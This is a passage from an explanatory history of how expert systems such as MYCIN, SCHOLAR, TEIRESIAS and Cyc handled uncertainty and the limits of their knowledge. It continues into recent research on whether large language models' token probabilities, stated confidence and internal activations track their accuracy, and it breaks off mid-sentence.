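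A program's calibration can also be ruined just because a disease is more common in one hospital than in another. Suppose that a disease affects 20% of patients in one hospital, and that a finding has a likelihood ratio of 16. The finding raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 4:1, so the program gives a probability of 80%. In a hospital where only 5% of patients have the disease, the correct probability is about 46%, but the program will still give 80% unless someone changes the prior.

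In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones presented a statistical approach to the problem of overlapping symptoms, using data from patients with indigestion. They gave each symptom a weight of evidence, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and then adjusted the weights by regression on patient records. They also treated calibration as a test such a system should pass, separate from how often its leading diagnosis was right.

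A good result on such a test still applies only to patients like those in the records. Adjusted weights are also a compromise, as MYCIN's hand-chosen certainty factors were. If a doctor has checked only one of two overlapping symptoms, the adjusted weight for that symptom is too low.

### Why researchers changed their minds

The basic mathematical argument for probability was older than expert systems. In the 1940s, the physicist Richard Cox showed that if degrees of belief are single numbers and meet a few natural conditions, they must obey the rules of probability. One condition is that a person's belief in a statement determines their belief in its denial. Another is that belief in "x and y" depends only on belief in y and on belief in x given y. Heckerman notes that everything in this argument was known by 1955, when John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". Supporters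 of Dempster-Shafer theory could reject the assumption that a degree of belief is a single number, since they represent belief with two.

Heckerman's proof that MYCIN's definition and formulas conflicted was more damaging, because many people used MYCIN's method. He presented it in Los Angeles in 1985, at the first of the annual workshops on uncertainty in AI. Pearl and Peter Cheeseman had started a fierce debate about probability at the main American AI conference the year before, and the workshops gave supporters of probability a place to meet. Shortliffe, now Heckerman's adviser, was very interested and gave him papers to help him prepare the work for publication. Heckerman extended the proof over the next year, but according to him, critics of probability were still in the majority. Their main remaining objection was that nobody had used probability to build a successful expert system.

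Shortliffe's account supports this. In his foreword to Heckerman's book, he recalls that researchers in the early 1970s tried probability and abandoned it for practical reasons: inaccurate independence assumptions, too many numbers to collect, difficulty in updating them, and too much computation. The newer work on networks had bothered him because it was mostly theoretical. He thought the old concerns would stand until someone built and validated a large system, and Pathfinder convinced him. His change of mind is strong evidence that a working example mattered, because he had more reason than most to defend the older method.

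Pathfinder depended on earlier advances in representing knowledge. In his 2016 talk *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl described the central change as modelling the domain instead of the procedures that experts applied to it. An expert supplies local pieces of knowledge about a disease and its symptoms, and the computer works out what the evidence implies. Pearl has traced his interest to a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart. Readers use letters to identify words, and also use their expectations about the sentence to identify letters. Neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR's method could reason in both directions like this, and Pearl wanted to do it with probability alone.

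The participants give different accounts of how the idea spread. Heckerman traces it to PROSPECTOR, the expert system for finding ore. Peter Hart, one of its designers, showed it to the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson, and it inspired them to create influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions and their value. In Heckerman's account, Pearl then heard Howard speak about the diagrams and began his own work. But Pearl (2005) wrote in *Influence Diagrams* that the diagrams at first had only a mild influence on automated reasoning, because they lacked formal foundations for features such as explicit independence and efficient calculation. Both accounts may be partly right, since the diagrams could have suggested the idea without supplying the theory needed to make it work.

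Stanford's students also helped to spread the new approach. In his book, Heckerman thanked a "Bayesian mafia" of colleagues there. He, Eric Horvitz and Jack Breese founded a company that built diagnostic systems from Bayesian networks, and Microsoft later bought it and hired all three. But Stanford's influence does not explain the whole change, since Pearl worked in Los Angeles, and Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen in Europe. The practical obstacles on Shortliffe's list had also become much smaller, which made probability a reasonable choice for people with no connection to Stanford.

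Certainty factors remained in use despite the argument against them. MYCIN's builders had turned its reasoning program into EMYCIN, a "shell" to which other people could add their own rules, and certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. In 1992, Heckerman and Shortliffe still described them as commonly used. Converting a working rule base to a Bayesian network took more than changing its numbers. Someone had to go back to the experts for priors, turn rules from symptom to disease into probabilities of symptoms given a disease, and identify causes missing from the rules.

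## How expert systems handled questions outside their knowledge

Certainty factors, belief functions and Bayesian networks all spread belief over a list of possibilities that someone has written in advance. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence, and the program reached the rest through tables or the patient's earlier cultures. There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms out of 120, but MYCIN's answers could never include an organism that was not on the list.

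The builders knew of this limitation, and one of their requirements for a suitable problem was that it fit a "closed world", meaning that a reasonably small vocabulary covers everything relevant. They thought gaps in the vocabulary were harder to fix than other faults, because overlapping rules can make up for a wrong reading or a missing rule but not for a missing concept. A chemistry program that describes molecules as balls and sticks cannot answer a question about electron density, however many rules it has. The builders admitted that they were always tempted to add more rules before rethinking the concepts, so they expected to be slow to correct such gaps.

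### McCarthy's tests

John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes a case that MYCIN handles badly. If a user tells the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera causes massive fluid loss.

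The advice was a reasonable answer to which drug kills the organism, but MYCIN could not detect that the patient urgently needed something else. Its variables stood for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, and it did not represent illness or death. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of McCarthy's lecture, adds that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do. To identify the danger in the cholera case, a program would have to represent two simultaneous processes, the drug killing the bacteria and the patient losing fluid. McCarthy considered finding a convenient way to express such knowledge a major unsolved problem.

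In a second test, McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which its builders had added to keep it from asking silly questions, but it did not use that rule to reject the culture. The builders called the test malicious, but acknowledged that users with no medical training, including one of the builders, had found similar bugs through ignorance.

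MYCIN had one explicit check for input outside its knowledge. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, it displayed "unrecognized response". This would have happened with *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after MYCIN was finished. But the check worked on single words, so the program would accept "male" and "amniotic fluid" for the same patient because each was a valid entry. The check also could not help a doctor who had never heard of *Legionella* and entered only the patient's symptoms.

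How much MYCIN's gaps in knowledge mattered depended on the user. "In the use of MYCIN, the physician is supposed to supply the common sense," McCarthy told a questioner in *Common Sense Reasoning*, and a physician would presumably know that cholera patients need fluids. When McCarthy asked experts whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others said it was not close to usable because it could not identify its own limitations. McCarthy suspected the second group might be underestimating doctors, and was unsure whether MYCIN itself needed common sense.

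The blind evaluation of MYCIN could not settle this, because its judges saw only meningitis cases, which the program was built to handle. Physicians also catch some errors more easily than others. Any doctor would notice that a man cannot have amniotic fluid. But doctors consult an expert program on questions where their own knowledge is weak, and those are the questions where they have the most trouble recognizing that a confident answer is outside the program's range.

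### Answering "no" when nothing is on record

A program that searches its knowledge base for a fact and doesn't find it can answer "no" or "I don't know". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, formally defined both policies. Under the open-world assumption, the program gives only answers it can prove from its data. Under the closed-world assumption, if it cannot prove a simple statement such as "flight 12 stops in Denver", it treats the statement as false. Without this assumption, an airline's database would need an entry for every city where the flight doesn't stop.

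The closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement "the patient has hepatitis or cirrhosis". The program can't prove that the patient has hepatitis, so it concludes that the patient doesn't. It concludes the same about cirrhosis, and together the two conclusions contradict the original statement. Reiter showed that this can't happen in Horn databases, which contain only facts and rules with at most one conclusion each and so can't express this kind of "or" statement. Such statements are common in medicine.

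Answers can be false even when they don't contradict each other. If a clerk forgets to enter a stop in Denver, the program will consistently answer that there is no stop there.

SCHOLAR, a program of the early 1970s that taught South American geography through dialogue, used a more cautious method. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) notes that "no" is a sensible answer to a question about a rock type missing from a complete catalogue of lunar samples, but a geography program with no record of volcanoes in the United States should not conclude that there are none. Even when knowledge of a subject is incomplete, some sets within it can be complete. Most American adults know the states well enough to say that Moldavia isn't one, even if they can't say whether it is a country. SCHOLAR's designers therefore marked the complete sets and had the program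 treat everything else as incomplete.

SCHOLAR first looked for a contradiction. Asked whether São Paulo is in Chile, it answered "no" because it had stored that São Paulo is in Brazil and that Brazil is distinct from Chile. This reasoning assumes that if the program finds only one location for a city, the city has no other. People make the same assumption and are sometimes wrong. One person told the researchers that Philadelphia is not in New Jersey because it is in Pennsylvania, but there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there may well be one in New Jersey.

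If SCHOLAR found no contradiction, it could try a "lack-of-knowledge inference". Suppose that a student asks whether Guyana produces rubber, and nothing is stored either way. The program took these steps:

- It found similar countries that do produce rubber, in this case Peru and Colombia.
- It checked how important rubber was among the stored facts about those countries.
- It checked how detailed its knowledge of Guyana's agricultural products was.
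- The more important rubber was elsewhere and the more the program had stored about Guyana, the more confidently it could answer "no".

Collins and colleagues summarize the reasoning as "I would know about it, if it were true", and call it a kind of inverse of induction. Induction suggests that a less familiar country produces rubber if several others do, while this reasoning suggests that a familiar country with no record of producing rubber probably doesn't produce it.

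A little probability shows how this relates to Reiter's two policies. Let p be the prior probability of a fact, and c the chance that the program would have the fact on record if it were true. If the program never records a falsehood, then when it finds no record,

P(true) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose that 30% of comparable countries produce rubber, and let c be the share of rubber-producing countries for which the program has a record of rubber. If c is 90%, finding no record for Guyana lowers the probability that it produces rubber from 30% to about 4%. If c is 20%, the probability falls only to about 26%. The closed-world assumption sets c to 100%, which makes the probability zero. If c is 0%, the missing record has no effect. SCHOLAR's comparisons were a rough way of estimating c for each question.

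People seem to expect memory to work in a similar way. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked 14 students to rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling, and the students judged whether she had ever seen a robin. Some versions added that she could not remember seeing one. Across ten such scenarios, this added information lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. With it, the average was −1.46 when the person was an expert on the subject and −0.10 when the person was a novice. The rating fell by 3.36 points for memorable things, such as a robin, and by 0.71 for less memorable ones, such as a wren.

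The students were judging invented characters, so the experiment shows what people think a missing memory means, not how often such inferences are correct. One person whom Collins and colleagues had interviewed used the inference to conclude, wrongly, that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil. A program has the same difficulty, because c depends on facts that nobody entered. SCHOLAR could check how much it had stored about Guyana, but even a long list of crops may leave one out.

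A second experiment by Gentner and Collins tested whether people judge their expertise by how many similar facts they can retrieve, and the results ruled this out. People must have some other sense of how well they know a subject, whereas SCHOLAR could rely only on its stored facts.

### Reasoning from what a program does not believe

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic, a formal logic for reasoning of the kind "I would know it if it were true." Moore's example was his belief that he had no older brother. He held it because he knew of no older brother and believed he would know if he had one, not because anyone had told him or because he had worked it out from other evidence.

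The logic adds one symbol, L, which stands for "I believe that". If p is the statement "I have an older brother", the argument runs:

1. p → Lp (if I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one)
2. not Lp (I do not believe that I have one)
3. therefore, not p

The first line is an ordinary premise, which someone has to supply. The program gets the second by examining its own beliefs and finding that p is not among them. If someone later tells the program that it has an older brother, the second line disappears and so does the conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. McCarthy's example in *Common Sense Reasoning* is a person who plans to ask a friend for a ride and drops the plan on learning that the friend's car is at the mechanic's.

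Examining one's own beliefs is circular, because each conclusion about what one doesn't believe can lead to new beliefs. Moore therefore defined an acceptable set of beliefs as one that contains exactly what follows from the premises together with Lq ("I believe q") for every statement q in the set and "not Lq" for every statement outside it. Some premises allow no such set, such as "if I do not believe p, then p is true" on its own. If p is not in the set, the premise implies p, so p must be included, but once p is included, nothing supports it. The single premise "if I believe p, then p is true" allows two sets, one with p and one without it.

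A program that uses this logic can trace its "no" to a stated premise that its knowledge of a subject is complete, which the closed-world assumption leaves implicit. A builder can include that premise for siblings but leave it out for diseases. The logic can't show that the premise is true. If Moore's parents had hidden a child from him, his premise would have been false, but his argument would still have been valid.

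It is also hard in practice for a program to assert that it does not believe something, because it must first establish that the statement does not follow from its other beliefs. For a small set of facts it can check every possibility, but no procedure always succeeds in full first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some members of a class. Working out what someone else does not know is hard for a related reason. *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) bases such conclusions on the premise that the other person has limited information and limited ways of reasoning from it, which again assumes that someone has listed those limits correctly.

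### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

The MYCIN group addressed the limits of the system's knowledge by looking for gaps in its rules. Randall Davis wrote the program TEIRESIAS to help experts correct and extend a knowledge base. Davis and Buchanan (1977), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, described its purpose as enabling a program to "know what it knows".

TEIRESIAS grouped existing rules by their conclusions and produced a statistical summary of each group, which Davis called a rule model. In an example that replaces MYCIN's medical terms with financial ones, six rules recommend an area for investment. The rule model records which topics most of these rules mention and which topics tend to occur together. For instance, rules that mention the client's tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market usually also mention the client's investment experience.

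An expert then types in a new rule: if the client's tax bracket is 50% and the client follows the market carefully, there is evidence (0.8) for investing in high technology. TEIRESIAS compares the rule with the model and displays a message that begins "I hate to criticize, Randy", pointing out that similar rules also include a condition about the client's experience. It offers to add this condition and suggests the value "moderate", taken from the current case because the new rule has to apply to this client. If the expert accepts the rule, TEIRESIAS recalculates the model.

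TEIRESIAS's rule models were a form of self-description that needed no extra work from the expert. The program also had descriptions of its data structures and could use "meta-rules" about which other rules to try first. But a rule model only summarizes existing rules, so it can't describe a subject that has none. If a system has six investment rules and none of them mentions the client's debts, the model won't show that debts matter, and a seventh rule that does mention them will look less typical than the others.

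The sample session in Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, shows how the program found a missing rule. Davis had deliberately deleted one of MYCIN's rules. The program then diagnosed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*, and asked the expert whether these identities were correct. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other organisms were missing. TEIRESIAS traced the error back in stages:

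1. It displayed the rule that had suggested *Pseudomonas*. One condition of this rule was that the bacterial family of the organism was "not known".
2. The expert said that the family should have been known, and that it was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that could have established this, with the conditions that had failed.
4. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and had rightly failed, so a rule must be missing.
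5. TEIRESIAS requested a rule that would identify the family in this case, and the expert supplied one.

The search was efficient because it reduced a vague complaint to one specific request. But it began only when an expert who already knew the right answer rejected the program's answer. Without that expert, the program would have presented *Pseudomonas* like any other conclusion.

The session also shows a weakness in MYCIN's tests for unknown values. The *Pseudomonas* rule treated "family not known" as a fact about the patient's case, but the family was unknown because the knowledge base was missing a rule. That gap left a blank in the advice and also let the *Pseudomonas* rule add a false organism to the list.

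Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Shortliffe developed a more systematic check for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that advised on cancer treatment. Their checker listed every combination of values for the conditions in a group of rules and reported any combination that no rule covered. For example, if a dose depended on blood count (low, normal or high) and on whether the patient had had radiotherapy, the checker would list six combinations and report any that had no rule. If no rule mentioned kidney function, the checker could not detect that the dose should also depend on it.

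According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, logical checks of a knowledge base could provide useful clues, such as a gap in a chain of rules, but were not enough in fields that depend on judgment and rules of thumb. The builders concluded that the best test was to run the knowledge base on cases. This finds gaps that logical checks miss, but only if someone thinks to include the right cases.

### An entry for "other" and a measure of conflict

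The builder of a probabilistic expert system can account for possibilities missing from a list by simply adding an entry for "something else". The noisy OR formula already does this for the causes of a symptom by including a term for other factors. For diagnoses, the builder can add "other disease" to the list and give it a prior probability.

Bayes' theorem then treats the new entry like any other. Suppose, with invented figures, that "other disease" has a prior of 1%, and that a patient's combination of findings has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under every listed disease. If its probability under "other disease" is 1 in 100, the posterior probability of "other disease" is

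(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.50

The doctor therefore learns that there is an even chance that the list doesn't cover the patient.

The figure of 1 in 100 is hard to justify. No expert can say how often an unnamed disease causes a particular set of findings, because the answer depends on which disease it is. If the builder had entered 1 in 1,000, the result would have been 9% instead of 50%. The builder can only guess the number for a disease that nobody has yet described. An entry for "other" is therefore most useful when the alternatives are known but too numerous to model, because records can then supply rough frequencies.

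Finn Jensen and colleagues in Denmark proposed a warning sign in 1990 that needs no model of the alternatives. It compares how probable the findings are separately with how probable they are together. For two findings a and b,

conflict = log₂( P(a) × P(b) / P(a and b) )

Findings that come from one disease usually occur together more often than they would by chance. Their joint probability is then larger than the product of their separate probabilities. The conflict is the base-2 logarithm of that product divided by the joint probability, so in this case it is negative. If two findings each have a probability of 0.1 but the network gives them a joint probability of 0.002, the product is 0.01, five times the joint probability, and the conflict is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A positive value suggests that a finding may be wrong or that the case may not fit the model.

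The calculation takes little computing time because a network can already work out these probabilities. To find the probability of each disease given the findings, a program divides by the probability of the findings. If it reports only the result, it discards the probability of the findings, much as Dempster's rule discards the conflict between sources.

A positive conflict can also come from a rare disease that is in the model. If h is some hypothesis, adding it to the findings changes the conflict to

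conflict with h = conflict − log₂( P(h given the findings) / P(h) )

Suppose the two findings raise the probability of a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.02, a factor of 20. Since log₂ 20 is about 4.3, the conflict falls from 2.3 to −2.0. The rare disease would explain why the findings occurred together, so the doctor should test for it before concluding that the model is at fault. If no listed disease removes the conflict, a case outside the model or a wrongly entered finding is more likely.

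The conflict measure cannot detect every gap in a network's knowledge. For a single finding, the two probabilities it compares are the same, so the conflict is always zero, however strange the finding is. More seriously, an unlisted disease may cause findings that fit a listed one, so a new infection that looks just like influenza produces no conflict in a network that includes influenza. The measure also uses only variables that the network contains, so it would not have detected the danger in McCarthy's cholera case, where the system had the correct organism but no information about the patient's need for fluids.

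### Brittleness and Cyc

By the late 1980s, builders of expert systems used the word "brittleness" for sharp failure just outside a system's range. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, and Douglas Lenat describe it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) as a high plateau of competence that ends in a sudden drop. Their example is a skin disease program that might diagnose a ten-year-old car with reddish spots as having measles.

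The brittleness of expert systems has been traced to the same source as their success, the narrowness of their tasks. Many practical tasks are narrow enough that 50 to 1,000 rules bring a program up to the level of a competent practitioner. But the experts who supply the rules leave out whatever never varies in their work. A factory scheduling program, for example, may represent each machine at only one level of detail. If someone accidentally drills a hole through a machine's base plate, most people would realize that the machine can still be used for large parts, though small ones might fall through. The program can't work this out because it can't switch to a more detailed representation of the machine.

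People also have limits, but they fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, compare the circuit with water pipes, or switch it off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that programs needed the same kind of support and should be given the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that living things get diseases. They thought that linking many expert systems together would not achieve this, because each one simplified the world in its own way.

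Lenat had already started a project called Cyc in 1984 to write this knowledle down. Three rough estimates suggested that about a million entries would be enough. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 entries each to get 900,000. Another assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour, or 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. The project was expected to take a decade, about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. After that, the program was expected to learn faster by reading than by having people enter facts, and eventually to make discoveries.

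Cyc lasted far longer than its planned decade. Lenat moved the project to a company, Cycorp, in 1994 and led it until his death in 2023. The knowledge base grew to millions of statements and the company found paying customers, but hand-coding, rather than reading text, remained the main source of the system's knowledge. Cycorp kept most of the system private, so outsiders had little chance to test whether breadth had made it less brittle. The estimated million entries were clearly too few to achieve the expected result.

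The plan also addressed only part of the problem of ignorance. General knowledge can expose some bad questions. For example, a program can reject the spotted car if it contains the facts that cars are not alive and that only living things get measles. For most questions, however, a larger knowledge base only increases the number of cases the program covers, and the program still needs a way to recognize a case it does not cover.

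### Teaching users where the program fails

Many practitioners dealt with the limits of a system's knowledge by choosing its problems carefully. In 1986 Daniel Bobrow, Sanjay Mittal and Mark Stefik of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto reviewed several expert-system projects and proposed guidelines for selecting suitable applications. Their guidelines were consistent with the MYCIN group's own list of conditions. Choosing problems carefully works as long as users bring only the kind of problem the builders had in mind.

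Clancey, who had argued about small certainty factors in 1976, came to think that the group had misunderstood what a knowledge base was. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

The program's rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under seven had puzzled him since 1975. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, such as when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work. The rule contains only the age limit, so neither the program nor a reader of the printout can identify the exceptions from it.

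Clancey concluded that students needed to learn how the program's model related to the parts of medical practice it left out. If he could start again, he would first show medical students cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to defeat it by bringing new cases from the clinic and explaining why it failed.

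## What a large model's stated confidence measures

Clancey's students could compare MYCIN's rules with the medicine they saw in the clinic and learn where the program failed. A large language model has no such rules to read, so a user needs some indication of how reliable each answer is. Researchers use three measures, which often differ. These are token probability, verbalized confidence and a reading from the model's internal activations.

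### How researchers obtain each signal

Anyone with access to a model's calculations can read off the probability it gave to each token it produced. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Users can get a model's verbalized confidence without access to its token probabilities by asking it for a rating, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100. Outsiders can rarely use any other measure with commercial models, because most companies do not release token probabilities.

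Activations are the thousands of intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token. To read them, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at one point in the network, and fit a weighted sum, called a probe, that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The probe doesn't change the model, but building one requires a copy of the model.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the three signals on 1,000 trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

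| Signal | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.554 |
| Token probability (how spread out the probabilities for the first token are) | 0.701 |
| Probe (six versions, at different points in the network) | 0.619 to 0.837 |

The model stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check, even though its activations contained a good deal of information that would have helped.

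### Why token probability also concerns wording

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose, with invented figures, that these answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and that wrong answers share the other 0.05. The model's probability for the fact is then 0.95, but its probability for the exact answer "Paris" is only 0.4. The difference of 0.55 reflects uncertainty about how to phrase the answer.

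A model can even rank a wrong answer first because the right answer's probability is split between different wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they may mean the same thing. If each has a probability of 0.3 and "typewriter" has 0.4, "typewriter" ranks first, even though the two words for a computer total 0.6.

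The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated these totals by sampling many answers to each question and having another model reduce each one to a short form. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Before post-training, these totals were well calibrated when the models answered in a word or a sentence.

The proposed explanation is that miscalibration would make a model worse at predicting text. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its most likely meaning for a certain group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict the text better by lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But this requires the model to predict which meaning its answer will have before it starts writing. That is hard when the answer comes at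 the end of a long calculation, and the models were indeed less reliably calibrated when they reasoned in writing first. Post-training also damaged their calibration.

### Temperature scaling and early self-assessment

Neural networks were overconfident before they were used in chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared image classifiers by their expected calibration error. This is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence, averaged across the groups and weighted by their size. A program that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an error of 20 points. On one set of images, a small network of 1990s design had an error of 4.9 points, while a 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points, although it was more accurate. One likely reason is that once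 a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score further only by raising its confidence.

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked surprisingly well. A network computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of option k = e^(z_k/T) / (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all options j)

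Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. If two options have scores that differ by 3, the favourite has a probability of 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.82 when T is 2. Developers choose T using examples with known answers. The favourite stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In the 110-layer network, adjusting T reduced the calibration error from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

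In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the options in multiple-choice questions with letters, so that each answer was a single token and its probability didn't depend on wording. The largest models' token probabilities were then well calibrated. For open questions, they had the model produce an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability of the token "True" then reflected how likely the model judged the answer to be true, rather than how likely its phrasing was. This also worked well, as long as the prompt included some worked examples.

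Even in these favourable conditions, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. Expert systems had similar trouble with cases outside their lists. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

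Later research on verbalized confidence was less encouraging. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that the confidence levels models stated were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and suggests that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The good calibration reported in 2022 was mainly in the token probabilities of models without post-training, whereas the public mostly uses post-trained assistants and sees only their words.

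### Measurements from 2026

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. Five models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The six sets of questions covered general trivia, science, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, judging whether a given answer is false, and life expectancy.

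On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident when judging other answers and on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right. On science and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

The life-expectancy test, LifeEval, shows this pattern most clearly because its difficulty is adjustable. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. Stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 points from the hardest version to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82. People show the same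 tendency, which arises whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty.

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, stated about the same confidence on easy and hard questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a calibration error of 3.1 points, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, had an error of 12.4. This comparison suggests that training for reasoning improved calibration, at least on a task where the probability can be worked out from well-known statistics.

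Michael and colleagues had also planned to test token probabilities, but the models' written reasoning interfered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so its probability reflects the preceding sentence more than any doubt about C. The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because their plan had no way to score them.

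ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. There were 50 questions of each type: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 82.7% right, but the researchers name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. That margin is negligible, because both models' Brier scores round to 0.103.

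A human volunteer's results show that someone can judge their own confidence well without being very accurate. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as the best models. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.21, so the volunteer was good at telling which answers were likely to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 0.14 by always stating its own accuracy, so its confidence ratings improved its score less than the volunteer's did. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than older Google models.

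On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess among four options is right. They were right considerably more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. This suggests that the models used 25% as a standard way to say "I don't know" and did not estimate their chances on each question.

### Where the stated number comes from

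*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model starts to compute its confidence rating before anyone asks for it. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B, with further tests on models of 7 and 24 billion parameters. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The network processes text in order, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

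The researchers took the activations at the line break from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and inserted them at the same place in a question on which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower it. The model had evidently assessed its answer before it was asked for a rating, then used that assessment to produce one. The assessment also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

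Stated confidence therefore contains information, but a model's activations may contain better information that doesn't reach the rating. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In one model, the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

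Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, from 1 if they are the same, through 0 if perpendicular, to −1 if opposite. For the two probes it stayed below 0.04, so moving the activations along one probe's direction hardly changes the other probe's reading. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the probes' directions were about as unrelated as random ones. The readings may still be correlated, since an easy question may raise both.

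These findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a stored assessment can determine the confidence a model states without being the best available predictor of accuracy. In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.71, which is useful but far from perfect. The studies also differed in timing, since Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances without first seeing an answer.

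Miao and Ungar also report that when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a similarity of −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written any solution, so the evidence doesn't show that the act of reasoning caused this.

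They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence:
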